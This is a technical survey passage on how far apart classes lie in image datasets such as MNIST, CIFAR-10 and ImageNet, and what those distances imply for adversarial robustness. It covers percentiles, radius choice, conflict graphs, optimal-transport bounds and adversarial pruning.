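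Label errors do not always produce a close pair. MNIST has 15 of them, yet no test image is closer than 0.812 in L∞ distance to a training image of another class. A mislabelled digit still differs strongly from every other digit in at least one pixel, because the edges of handwritten strokes rarely coincide exactly. The minimum distance approaches zero only when an image with a wrong or disputed label has a near-copy with a different label.

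Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for near-copies. They trained a network, used its internal features to find the nearest training image for each test image, and inspected the pairs in order of distance until 20 in a row showed different content. They counted as duplicates exact copies, versions of the same camera shot with altered colour or position, and different shots so similar that telling them apart takes a second glance. CIFAR-10 had 286 duplicates between the test and training sets and 39 within the test set. CIFAR-100 had 891 and 104, respectively.

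These counts depend on the search method and on what the annotator accepts as a duplicate. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports about 800 near-duplicates in CIFAR-10's test set, found by inspecting each image's ten nearest neighbours in L2 and in a measure of structural similarity. Barz and Denzler inspected only the nearest neighbour and did not search within the training set, where a duplicate would affect the train-train minimum.

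Most duplicates probably have matching labels and so do not lower any out-of-class distance. The evidence for this is indirect. Barz and Denzler trained a ResNet-110 and tested it on the test images that have duplicates in the training set. Its error rate on these images was zero for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for CIFAR-100. A network that has memorised its training labels would tend to repeat a conflicting label and misclassify the test image. The result therefore suggests that few or none of CIFAR-10's duplicates have conflicting labels, though up to about 26 of CIFAR-100's might.

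Two images that a person recognises at once as duplicates may be far apart in pixel terms. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes values along a sharp black-and-white edge by up to 1, so the L∞ distance between the two versions can be close to its maximum. Even if they had different labels, the two versions would not limit robustness to small L∞ perturbations. An audit for duplicates and a search for close pairs find different images, so neither can replace the other.

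### Inspecting and reporting the closest pairs

Distance alone does not show why two images are close. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed copies of CIFAR test images from Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million photographs from which both CIFAR datasets come. Earlier work had discarded everything within an L2 distance of 2000/255, or 7.84, of a CIFAR-10 test image. That rule caught nearly 14 million images, almost none of them duplicates. Below a distance of 3.0, most were duplicates. The closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10, at 2.83, fall inside this range. They could be two versions of one photograph or two plain backgrounds with small objects, and someone has to look at them to find out.

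On ImageNet, inspecting two similar images with different labels may not show whether either is mislabeled. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) identifies pairs of classes that divide visually indistinguishable images, such as images of sunglasses. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) adds "laptop" and "notebook", whose definitions overlap. If two nearly identical photographs carry these two labels, neither label is an error that an annotator could correct. Merging the classes is one remedy, because the photographs then no longer count as an out-of-class pair.

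Experts can also disagree about which labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues collected earlier audits of ImageNet's validation set and found that 57.2% of the images had been reviewed in more than one audit. Only 33% of all the images had the same label in every audit that reviewed them. A minimum distance measured after correcting labels therefore depends on whose corrections the researcher uses.

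This is one reason to report distances both before and after any removal. Another is that the two sets of distances have different uses. A benchmark scores classifiers against the labels in its files, including the wrong ones, so a conflict caused by a wrong label in the test set lowers the best possible score. The uncorrected distances are therefore the right ones for bounding that score, while the corrected distances are better for judging whether cats and dogs themselves look alike.

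Removing images also requires a reason other than closeness. Removing the closest pair never lowers the minimum distance and usually raises it, so anyone who continues long enough can reach any separation they want. Yang and colleagues mention a defence called adversarial pruning, which removes training examples until the classes are a chosen distance apart. This is a legitimate way to prepare training data, but it would be circular as a way to measure separation. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in their own study by showing the removed images and their labels, so readers can judge the reasons for removal.

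### Larger datasets

Few measurements exist for larger datasets, and the most recent appear to date from 2024. Park and colleagues repeated the L∞ measurement on Restricted ImageNet and obtained a train-train minimum of 0.235 and a test-train minimum of 0.271, compared with 0.180 and 0.224 in the earlier study. Their CIFAR-10 figure differs from the earlier one only by rounding, but the two train-train minimums on Restricted ImageNet differ by 14 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Different resizing or a different set of removed images could explain the difference. The minimums in both studies are far larger than ε = 0.005.

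The reported results for CIFAR-100 are inconsistent. The minimum distance is zero in L1 and L2, which means that two identical images have different labels, but 0.067 in L∞, where identical images would also be at distance zero. The zeros are plausible, since Barz and Denzler found exact duplicates in CIFAR-100. The L∞ figure may come from a filtered set or may be a mistake. Even if it is correct, half of it is 0.033, barely above the usual radius of 0.031.

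Park and colleagues also report averages, but these seem to measure a different quantity from those of Yang and colleagues. For CIFAR-10's training set in L∞, Yang and colleagues average the out-of-class distances of individual images and get 0.479. Park and colleagues get 0.309, apparently by finding the smallest distance between each pair of classes and averaging over the pairs. Their largest value, 0.412, is below Yang and colleagues' mean.

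*OCCAM* (2024) reports that the classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, are well separated in L1, L2 and L∞. But it measures distances between features that trained networks extract from the images, not between pixels. A tiny change in pixels can change these features a lot, so a large distance between features does not guarantee a large distance between images. The paper also describes real image datasets as having little or no label noise, which is hard to reconcile with the error rate of nearly 6% that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set.

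For the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the minimum distance between classes is probably near zero before any cleaning. Kisel and colleagues show pixel-for-pixel duplicates between the training and validation sets, and one such pair with different labels would make the minimum zero. Restricted ImageNet avoids many of these conflicts because it merges similar classes. For instance, two photographs of the same dog labeled as different breeds both count as "dog". The separation of 0.180 on Restricted ImageNet therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the full dataset.

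## Summarising the distances by percentiles

Each image has its own out-of-class distance, so CIFAR-10's training set yields 50,000 distances. One mislabelled image can determine the minimum. In SVHN, removing three images raised the minimum from zero to 0.094.

The mean has the opposite fault, because a few close pairs barely affect it. CIFAR-10's mean L∞ distance is 0.479. If 500 of the 50,000 images had a distance of 0.02 instead, the mean would fall only to about 0.474. Yet each of those 500 images would belong to a conflicting pair at ε = 0.031.

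The random-label experiment by Yang and colleagues shows the same effect on real images. Assigning CIFAR-10's labels at random cut the minimum train-train distance from 0.212 to 0.125 but the mean only from 0.479 to 0.476. On Restricted ImageNet, the minimum fell from 0.180 to zero and the mean from 0.492 to 0.485. It would be hard to tell real labels from random ones by the means alone.

### The distance that 95% of examples exceed

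Huster and colleagues report a value between these extremes, the distance that 95% of examples reach or exceed. The table gives their figures and adds the half-distances.

| Norm | MNIST | Half | CIFAR-10 | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 29.4 | 14.7 | 170.8 | 85.4 |
| L2 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| L∞ | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.196 |

The L∞ half-distance is 125/255 for MNIST and 50/255 for CIFAR-10, so MNIST's distance is 2.5 times CIFAR-10's in this norm. But in L1, CIFAR-10's distance is almost six times MNIST's, partly because its images have about four times as many values.

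Huster and colleagues call these figures the 95th percentile, but in ordinary usage they are the 5th percentile of the out-of-class distances, because 95% of the distances lie above them. Their text explains the figures correctly, and the means that Yang and colleagues measured confirm this reading. If 95% of CIFAR-10's L∞ distances were at most 0.392, and the rest were at most 1, the largest possible L∞ distance, the mean could be no more than 0.95 × 0.392 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.422, well below the measured 0.479. For MNIST, the same calculation gives at most 0.981, against a measured mean of 0.990.

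### The ceiling in L∞

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images can differ by at most 1 in L∞, so a half-distance cannot exceed 0.5. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. The classifier gives this grey image a single label, so it can be both correct and robust on only one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, which limits robust accuracy at this radius to 10%.

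MNIST's half-distance of 0.490 is 98% of this ceiling because MNIST digits are nearly white strokes on a nearly black background. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found a minimum distance of 0.88 among 10,000 MNIST images. They conclude that turning one digit into another almost always requires flipping at least one pixel between almost black and almost white. A single such pixel brings the L∞ distance close to 1, however similar the two digits are elsewhere.

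A classifier can exploit this contrast by first rounding each pixel to black or white. If a pixel was fully black or fully white, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5. The large L∞ distance therefore reflects the contrast of MNIST images as much as the differences between digits. In L2, the grey image is up to 14 away from an MNIST image, so it has little bearing on the half-distance of 2.03.

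### Why 95% of examples can be robust

Huster and colleagues conclude that some classifier is provably robust on 95% of examples against perturbations of size c/2, where c is the distance in their table. The argument considers only the examples whose out-of-class distance is at least c. Any two of these with different labels are at least c apart, so the piecewise function described earlier can protect them all against every perturbation smaller than c/2.

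The nearest-neighbour rule protects each stored example against perturbations smaller than half its distance to the nearest example of another class, without discarding any examples. On CIFAR-10, this protects at least 95% of the stored images against L∞ perturbations below 50/255.

We cannot tell from the percentile how far the remaining 5% of images (2,500 in CIFAR-10's training set) are from other classes. If two images from different classes are closer than c, both belong to the 5%, but they could be nearly identical or almost c apart. We also cannot tell how many of these images a classifier could still protect at c/2. It may protect some of them, so 95% is not an upper bound on robust accuracy.

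### From one number to the whole distribution

The minimum, mean and percentile of the L∞ distances for CIFAR-10 imply very different limits on robustness. The minimum and mean below are the train-train figures from Yang and colleagues, and the percentile is from Huster and colleagues.

| Summary | Distance | Half, in units of 1/255 | Half, as a multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.212 | 27 | 3.4 |
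| 5th percentile | 0.392 | 50 | 6.3 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 61 | 7.6 |

A classifier can protect every training image against perturbations smaller than 27/255, and at least 95% of them against perturbations smaller than 50/255. Half the mean distance gives no such guarantee, because the mean does not determine what share of images lie above or below it. The 5th percentile is about two-thirds of the way from the minimum to the mean, so only a small share of the images are nearly as close to another class as the closest image is.

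Percentiles, like the minimum, will usually be too high if they are computed from a small subset of the images. Risse and colleagues found a minimum of 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.212 for the full training set.

The best summary is therefore a plot of the whole distribution, with the number of images stated. In a cumulative plot, the height of the curve at a given distance is the share of images whose nearest out-of-class example is at that distance or closer. At 2ε, this is the share of images that belong to at least one conflicting pair.

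Risse and colleagues plot the distance distributions for six datasets. In L1 and L2, the curves differ mainly in scale, which depends on the number of values per example. In L∞, they differ much more. MNIST's distances run from 0.88 to 1.00, CIFAR-10's from 0.27 to 0.70, and those of a German traffic-sign dataset from 0.07 to 0.62.

Each class should also have its own curve. The 2,500 closest images in CIFAR-10's training set might come equally from all ten classes, or they might be 1,250 cats and 1,250 dogs, a quarter of each of those two classes. The overall percentile would be the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues warn that average test accuracy can similarly hide failures on a rare class.

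### Choosing a test radius

Most researchers choose ε by convention. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255 in L2. *SORA* (2026) also uses 8/255, but lowers it to 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST to keep the perturbations imperceptible and avoid changing an image's true class. Risse and colleagues know of no published reasons for the usual values. Of the 22 conference papers from 2019 and 2020 that they examined, 12 report results for only one value of ε.

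The choice of radius can change which method looks best. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, including adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs each training image within ε and the network learns to label the perturbed version correctly. Adversarial training had the lowest error of the four at a radius of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%).

The distribution of distances gives an upper limit on a sensible radius ε. To rule out conflicting pairs, ε must be below half the minimum distance (27/255 for CIFAR-10's training set). If conflicts are acceptable for up to 5% of the images, ε can be as large as half the 5th percentile, or 50/255. The conventional 8/255 is well below both. A radius below these limits may still be preferable for other reasons, such as keeping perturbations imperceptible.

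Risse and colleagues consider ε = 0.3 reasonable for MNIST but impossible for the traffic signs. The traffic-sign distances support the second judgement, since the largest is 0.62 and at ε = 0.3 every image with a distance of 0.6 or less belongs to a conflicting pair. For CIFAR-10, they say that any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from about 0.25, the full distance a perturbation must cover to turn an image into one of another class. But conflicts begin at half the smallest distance, which is about 0.135 on their 10,000 images and 0.106 on the full training set.

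*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives a theoretical version of choosing a radius by percentile. It derives the radius from a tolerance and the distribution's margin rate, which measures how separable the classes are. With a tolerance of 5%, the most robust classifier at that radius has an ordinary error at most 5 percentage points above the lowest possible, and it disagrees with the most accurate classifier on at most 5% of inputs. But for some distributions, any radius above the permitted range makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

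*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) sets the test radius at half the minimum distance between classes, which gives 0.106 for CIFAR-10. It tests networks with random noise within this radius, which is much easier to resist than an attack. Since the classes cannot overlap at this radius, any loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle. The score is the change in accuracy under noise, divided by the accuracy without it. With ordinary training, a network's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 59.3%, a score of −35%. Training with noise of up to 0.07 almost removed the loss, with 88.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.3% on noisy ones.

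However, half the minimum distance was a poor guide to the best amount of training noise. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was highest with about a tenth of that much noise, although the gain over ordinary training was not statistically significant. On a two-dimensional dataset, the best amount was almost the full minimum distance. Siedel and colleagues suggest this could be because most points in that dataset are much farther from the other class than the closest pair are from each other. If so, a percentile of the distances would have been a better guide than the minimum.

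### A separate radius for each example

Some training methods use a different radius for each image. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that one radius for all images is too large for those near another class and too small for the rest. Their method starts with several epochs (passes through the training data) at a fixed ε. It then attacks each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still gives the correct label, the radius grows by a small step. If not, the method attacks again at the current radius, and reduces the radius only if that attack also succeeds. Each new radius is averaged with the previous one so that it changes gradually.

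On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 under their strongest direct attack fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, they compared the method with training at a fixed 16/255, using attacks targeted at a randomly chosen wrong class. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.7% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 49.1% to 54.6%, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 35.8% to 22.7%.

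Balaji and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that regions of radius 8/255 around CIFAR-10 images of different classes overlap. The measured distances do not support this for the training images. The closest two with different labels are 54/255 apart, so their regions would overlap only at a radius of 27/255 or more. The overlap that Balaji and colleagues illustrate involves a bird and deer images outside the training set. Their algorithm adjusts each image's radius according to whether an attack fools the current network, without measuring distances between images, so a small radius may reflect a weakness of the network. Still, they found that many images with small radii looked ambiguous to people.

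Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) also adapts to the network's own boundary. It pushes the boundary away from each correctly labelled example until the distance reaches a set maximum, and trains on misclassified examples with an ordinary loss (as described in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, 2023). *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA did not improve on standard adversarial training under strong attacks such as AutoAttack. The method proposed in that paper doesn't search for each radius but calculates it with a fixed formula, which gives larger perturbations to examples the network already handles robustly. This appears to be the most recent method of this kind, and the 2025 and 2026 papers above still use one radius per dataset.

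Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, use the distances between examples directly. An example's Voronoi cell is the set of inputs at least as close to it as to any other training example. During training, the attacker may move an image anywhere in its cell, so there is no ε to choose. In practice, they consider only the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes, and the attack stops before a step that would enter one of their cells. The attacker can move exactly half the out-of-class distance towards the nearest example of another class, and often farther in other directions.

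On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's network kept 76.3% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a well-known network that Madry and colleagues trained at 0.3. Averaged over all the radii tested, accuracy was 81% compared with 67%. Much of this gain may come from the larger perturbations in training, because standard adversarial training at 0.4 reached 76% when run for longer. The tests used only two simple gradient attacks, so stronger attacks might lower all of these figures.

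On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi network and the standard one both averaged 29%, but the Voronoi network had lower clean accuracy and was more robust to larger perturbations. In L∞, every CIFAR-10 cell extends at least 27/255 in all directions towards other classes, more than three times the usual training radius. The Voronoi network may have been unable to fit such large regions.

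## Turning close pairs into a bound on robust accuracy

A cumulative plot of the distances gives the share of examples that belong to at least one conflicting pair at a given ε. A classifier does not have to fail on all of these examples, because failing on one can resolve several conflicts. The highest achievable robust accuracy therefore depends on which examples conflict with each other.

### The conflict graph

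The conflict graph at ε has a point for every example in the dataset and a line, called an edge, between any two examples that have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. No classifier can be correct and robust at both ends of an edge, so the examples on which it fails must include at least one end of every edge. If the smallest set of examples that includes at least one end of every edge has k members, every classifier fails on at least k of the n examples, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − k/n.

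Some classifier reaches this value. After we remove those k examples, any two remaining examples with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so the nearest-neighbour rule built from the remaining n − k examples is correct and robust on all of them. This works in every norm and for any number of classes, provided the classifier always gives the same input the same label.

Raising ε can add edges but never removes any, so the best robust accuracy cannot rise. For CIFAR-10's training set in L∞, the graph has no edges when ε is below 0.106, so the bound is 100% for those values.

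In this example, a dataset has ten points in the plane, with L2 distances. One point of class B lies at (0, 0), four points of class A lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and five more B points are far away. At ε = 0.6, two points of different classes conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart, so the graph has four edges, which join (0, 0) to each of the A points. Half of the ten points have a close neighbour of the other class, but a classifier that labels the whole area around the four A points as A fails only on the B point at (0, 0). It is correct and robust on the other nine points, so its robust accuracy is 90%. A classifier that failed on the four A points instead would have a robust accuracy of 60%.

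The share of examples whose out-of-class distance exceeds 2ε, 50% in this case, is therefore a lower bound on the best classifier's robust accuracy, not an upper bound. For CIFAR-10's training set, this lower bound is 95% at L∞ radii just below 50/255.

We can raise this minimum a little, because examples of the same class never conflict. A classifier can therefore protect every conflict-free example and all the conflicting examples of one class. With ten classes, the most common class among the conflicting examples makes up at least a tenth of them, which raises the 95% to 95.5%. With two classes, it makes up at least half. In the ten-point example, the most common class is A, and protecting its four points gives the full 90%.

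To get an upper bound, we need to know how many conflicts one example can have. If no example conflicts with more than Δ others, failing on one example resolves all the conflicts of at most Δ + 1 examples, itself and those it conflicts with. So if m examples have conflicts, the classifier must fail on at least m/(Δ + 1) of them. In the ten-point example, this is 5/5 = 1. If every conflicting example had only one partner, the classifier would have to fail on half of them.

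### Two classes: matching and optimal transport

With two classes, a computer can quickly find the smallest set that touches every edge. A matching is a collection of conflicting pairs in which no example appears twice. Every classifier fails at least once on each pair, so if a matching has k pairs, every classifier fails at least k times. By the König–Egerváry theorem, in a graph with two sides (here, the two classes), the number of pairs in the largest matching equals the size of the smallest set that touches every edge. In the ten-point example, all four edges share the point (0, 0), so the largest matching has one pair.

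Bhagoji and colleagues obtain the bound for any two distributions from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Suppose the two classes are equally likely. Moving probability from an example x of one class to an example x′ of the other costs 0 if the attacker can turn both into the same input, and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost of moving the whole of one class onto the other, their Theorem 1 states that

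minimum loss = (1 − C)/2,

where the loss is one minus the robust accuracy.

For example, take four cats and four dogs, and suppose that at most three cats can each be paired with a different conflicting dog. Three of the four moves then add nothing to C, so C = 1/4 and the minimum loss is 3/8, or three failures among eight images. If no images conflict, C is 1 and the minimum loss is zero. If every cat can be paired with a different conflicting dog, C is 0 and the minimum loss is 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves. The theorem also covers continuous distributions and guarantees that some classifier reaches the minimum.

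Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. From each training set they took 2,000 images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10 and dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST. They measured the distance between each image in one class and each image in the other, recorded 0 for distances of at most 2ε and 1 for the rest, and passed the table to a standard matching program.

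In L2, the minimum loss reaches 1/2 at a much larger ε on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. However, CIFAR-10 images also have more values, which increases the L2 distances between them, so the comparison is weak evidence that cats and horses are easier to tell apart than a 3 and a 7.

In L∞, the minimum loss for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is almost always zero until ε reaches 0.5. It then jumps to 1/2, because the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, the minimum loss stays at zero up to an ε of about 0.2.

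This 0.2 is nearly twice the 0.106 at which the first conflict appears in the full training set, mainly because Bhagoji and colleagues compared far fewer images. Their sample has 4 million pairs of images from different classes, about one in 281 of the 1.125 billion in the full set. It includes the full set's closest pair only if that pair is a cat and a horse and both are among the 2,000 images they took from the 5,000 in each class. A minimum loss of exactly zero at ε = 0.2 means that no cat in the sample lies within 0.4 of any horse. The sample may also contain a few closer pairs that don't show on the plotted curve, since one conflict among 4,000 images raises the loss by only 0.025 percentage points.

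The minimum loss must still be small at a radius of 0.19 even for all ten classes and all 50,000 images, because fewer than 5% of the images have a neighbour of another class within 0.38, twice that radius. At the usual radius of 0.031, the choice of sample makes no difference. Yang and colleagues note that bounds from optimal transport give a minimum error of zero for typical radii, which agrees with the separation they measured.

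### Three or more classes

The matching argument fails with more than two classes. Suppose three examples, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. At ε = 0.5 in L2, any two of them conflict, so a deterministic classifier must fail on at least two of the three. But the largest matching has only one pair, because a second pair would have to reuse an example. Finding the smallest number of failures is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

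A randomised classifier can do better on this triangle. Dai and colleagues consider classifiers that give each input a probability for every label and then draw one label. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can move any two of the three examples to the midpoint between them, but no input is within reach of all three. At each midpoint, the classifier can give each of the two possible labels with probability 1/2. Every example then gets its correct label at least half the time, so robust accuracy is 50%, compared with 33% for the best classifier that does not randomise.

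No classifier can exceed 50%, because the attacker can randomise too. If the three examples are equally likely and the attacker moves each one to either of its two midpoints with equal probability, every midpoint is equally likely to have come from either of the two examples it lies between, so the classifier can do no better than guess between their labels.

Randomisation stops helping once all three examples can be moved to a common input. The centre of the triangle is 1/√3, or about 0.577, from each corner. From that radius on, the attacker can move any of the three examples to the centre, where the classifier's three probabilities add up to 1. The best robust accuracy therefore drops to 33%, with or without randomisation. L∞ has no interval like the one between 0.5 and 0.577, because the inputs within ε of an example form a box, and if every two of three boxes overlap, all three share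 a point.

When the three examples are not equally likely, the best robust accuracy is the largest of their probabilities if a common input exists. If none exists, it is the larger of that probability and 1/2. Dai and colleagues print these expressions as losses, but their formula for the optimum shows that they are accuracies.

That formula is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which both the objective and the constraints are sums of the unknowns. Write q(x) for the probability that the classifier labels x correctly under the worst permitted perturbation, and p(x) for the probability of drawing x from the dataset. Then

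best robust accuracy = the largest possible sum of p(x)·q(x),

where no q(x) is negative and the values of q add up to at most 1 over every group of examples from different classes that can all reach a common input.

Every classifier satisfies these constraints, since the probabilities it assigns at the common input add up to 1. Conversely, any q that satisfies them comes from some classifier. At each input, this classifier gives each class the largest q of any example in that class that can be perturbed to that input, and assigns any leftover probability arbitrarily. With two classes, the program has an optimal solution in which every q is 0 or 1, so randomising does not improve the optimum, and the result equals the bound from matching.

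Setting up the program requires finding all the groups. In L2, several examples can reach a common input if a ball of radius ε can contain them all. Dai and colleagues calculate the radius of the sphere through the examples from their distances alone, as 1/√(2s), where s is the sum of all entries in the inverse of the matrix of squared distances. For the triangle above, s is 3/2 and the radius is 0.577. If a triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees, a smaller ball with the longest side as its diameter contains it, so all three examples can reach a common input whenever the two farthest apart conflict.

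### Bracketing the multi-class optimum

The exact program for ten classes needs groups of up to ten examples, which takes too much computation for a full dataset. Dai and colleagues therefore bound the optimum above and below with quantities that are easier to compute. The table gives their running times for CIFAR-10's training set at an L2 radius of 4.

| Method | What it gives | Time |
|---|---|---|
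| Linear program with pairs only | upper bound on robust accuracy | 3 minutes |
| Linear program with pairs and triples | tighter upper bound | 2.9 hours |
| Linear program with groups of up to four | still tighter upper bound | more than a day |
| Matching for each pair of classes | looser upper bound | 5 minutes |
| Caro–Wei bound | lower bound on the best robust accuracy | 3 minutes |

Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints, so it can raise the program's maximum but never lower it. Treating each pair of classes separately gives an even looser bound, because it amounts to giving the classifier two candidate labels, one of them correct, before it predicts.

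The Caro–Wei bound is a lower bound on the optimum. It comes from putting the examples in random order and keeping each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. No two kept examples conflict, and an example with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). In the ten-point example, the five distant points are always kept, each of the four A points is kept with probability 1/2, and the B point between them is kept with probability 1/5. The expected number kept is 7.2, so some set of at least eight points has no conflicts, although the true maximum is nine. Dai and colleagues tighten the bound by making examples with a high q in the linear program more likely to come early. With suitable weights, the tightened bound is exactly nine here.

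At small radii the brackets are narrow. At an L2 radius of 3, CIFAR-10 has about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million groups of four, but including them does not change the bound, because at small radii the program with pairs only gives almost every example a q of 0 or 1. If all the members of a group conflict with each other, at most one can have a q of 1, so the constraint on the whole group already holds. The larger groups matter only when many examples have a q near 1/2, as in the triangle. In the three-class problems that Dai and colleagues solved exactly, they began to matter at a loss of about 40%. The lower bound becomes loose from a radius of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10.

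The conflicts are concentrated in a few pairs of classes. At a radius of 3 on MNIST, the digit pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher minimum losses than any other pair. At a radius of 4 on CIFAR-10, birds and deer have the highest minimum loss, and frogs conflict often with both. Bhagoji and colleagues computed their bound for cats and horses, which are not among the hardest pairs. They report similar results for other pairs, but in L2 a bound from one pair can miss most of the conflicts in a dataset.

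The bound also depends on the number of images. The next table gives the minimum losses that Dai and colleagues calculated for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 in L2.

| ε | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | Test set, about 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
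| 4 | not computed | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The full training set has about six times as many images per class as the smaller samples, and its minimum loss is higher at every radius computed. A bound from a small sample, like a minimum distance from one, therefore tends to overstate the robust accuracy possible on a larger sample. Training and test samples of equal size give similar minimum losses.

MNIST also shows that the share of conflicting images can far exceed the share of failures. About 5% of its training images have a neighbour of another class within an L2 distance of 4.06, which puts them in conflicting pairs at a radius of 2.03. Yet Dai and colleagues report a minimum loss of zero for all ten classes at a radius of 2. That figure must be rounded, since three of the classes alone have a loss of 0.45%, but the true loss is still far below 5%.

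*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends the link with optimal transport to any number of classes for continuous distributions. The task is to move all the class distributions together at the lowest joint cost, and the solution gives both the best classifier and the best attack. The theory is exact and more general than the linear program. But as Dai and colleagues point out, the algorithm used to compute the bound in practice is approximate, and its result approaches the true value only as a smoothing parameter shrinks.

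### Adversarial pruning

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses the smallest set that touches every conflict in a defence called adversarial pruning. The defence removes this set from the training data, so that no two remaining examples with different labels conflict at a chosen radius r, and then trains a classifier on the rest. The paper applies it to non-parametric classifiers, whose answer at an input depends on the training data near it, such as nearest-neighbour rules, decision trees and random forests (groups of decision trees that vote).

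With two classes, matching finds the smallest set of examples to remove. On a graph with n examples and m conflicts, the fastest standard algorithm takes time proportional to m√n, which is manageable because few pairs conflict at small radii. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. The usual version picks any conflicting pair, removes both examples and repeats until no conflicts remain. On the ten-point example, it removes the central B point and one A point, although removing the B point alone would have been enough.

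The greedy method also gives quick upper and lower bounds on the best achievable robust accuracy for any number of classes. If it removes k pairs, every classifier fails on at least k examples, because the pairs share no examples, and some classifier fails on at most 2k.

The counterpart of pruning for a whole distribution is to choose a region for each class so that any two regions are at least 2r apart and a random example is as likely as possible to fall in the region for its own class. A classifier that gives each region's label to every input within r of that region has the highest possible robust accuracy at r. Yang and colleagues call it the r-optimal classifier. At r = 0, it is the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible without an attacker. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) studies when a non-parametric method trained on pruned data converges to the r-optimal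 classifier as the training set grows.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets with L∞ attacks, scaling every feature to between 0 and 1. They reduced the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images to 25 features each with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They measured robustness as the average distance from a correctly classified test example to the nearest adversarial example that the attack found. The table shows some of their results with r = 0.3 for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, on which the attack is exact.

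| Dataset | Training examples kept | Test accuracy before | After | Average distance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 97.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.137 | 0.193 |
| Diabetes | 66.7% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |
| Fourclass | 68.4% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.090 | 0.278 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 85.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress or sandal | 87.3% | 100% | 98.0% | 0.075 | 0.089 |
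| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 61.2% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |

Since these are two-class problems, the share of examples kept is the best robust accuracy that any classifier can reach on the training set at ε = 0.3. For MNIST, this is 85.6%. For the original images, the bound at the same radius would be 100%, because no two training images with different labels are closer than 0.737 in L∞. Reducing the images to 25 features creates the conflicts. A conflict graph therefore applies only to attacks on the representation used to measure the distances.

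Pruning increased the average distance for all nine datasets and all four types of classifier tested, by factors from 1.04 to 4.69. For the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, it matched or beat the earlier defence of Wang and colleagues on every dataset. Adversarial training reduced this rule's robustness on eight of the nine. For decision trees, a method designed for trees beat pruning on some datasets.

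These gains come with a loss of accuracy, which the distance measure does not reflect because it covers only correctly classified examples. On Fourclass, the average distance tripled while accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. The average distances in the table are also all below the pruning radius of 0.3. Pruning separates the training examples, but a test example may lie much nearer to the boundary. Even the kept training examples have no guarantee at 0.3, because the nearest-neighbour rule in these experiments compared inputs in L2, while the pruning and the attacks used L∞.

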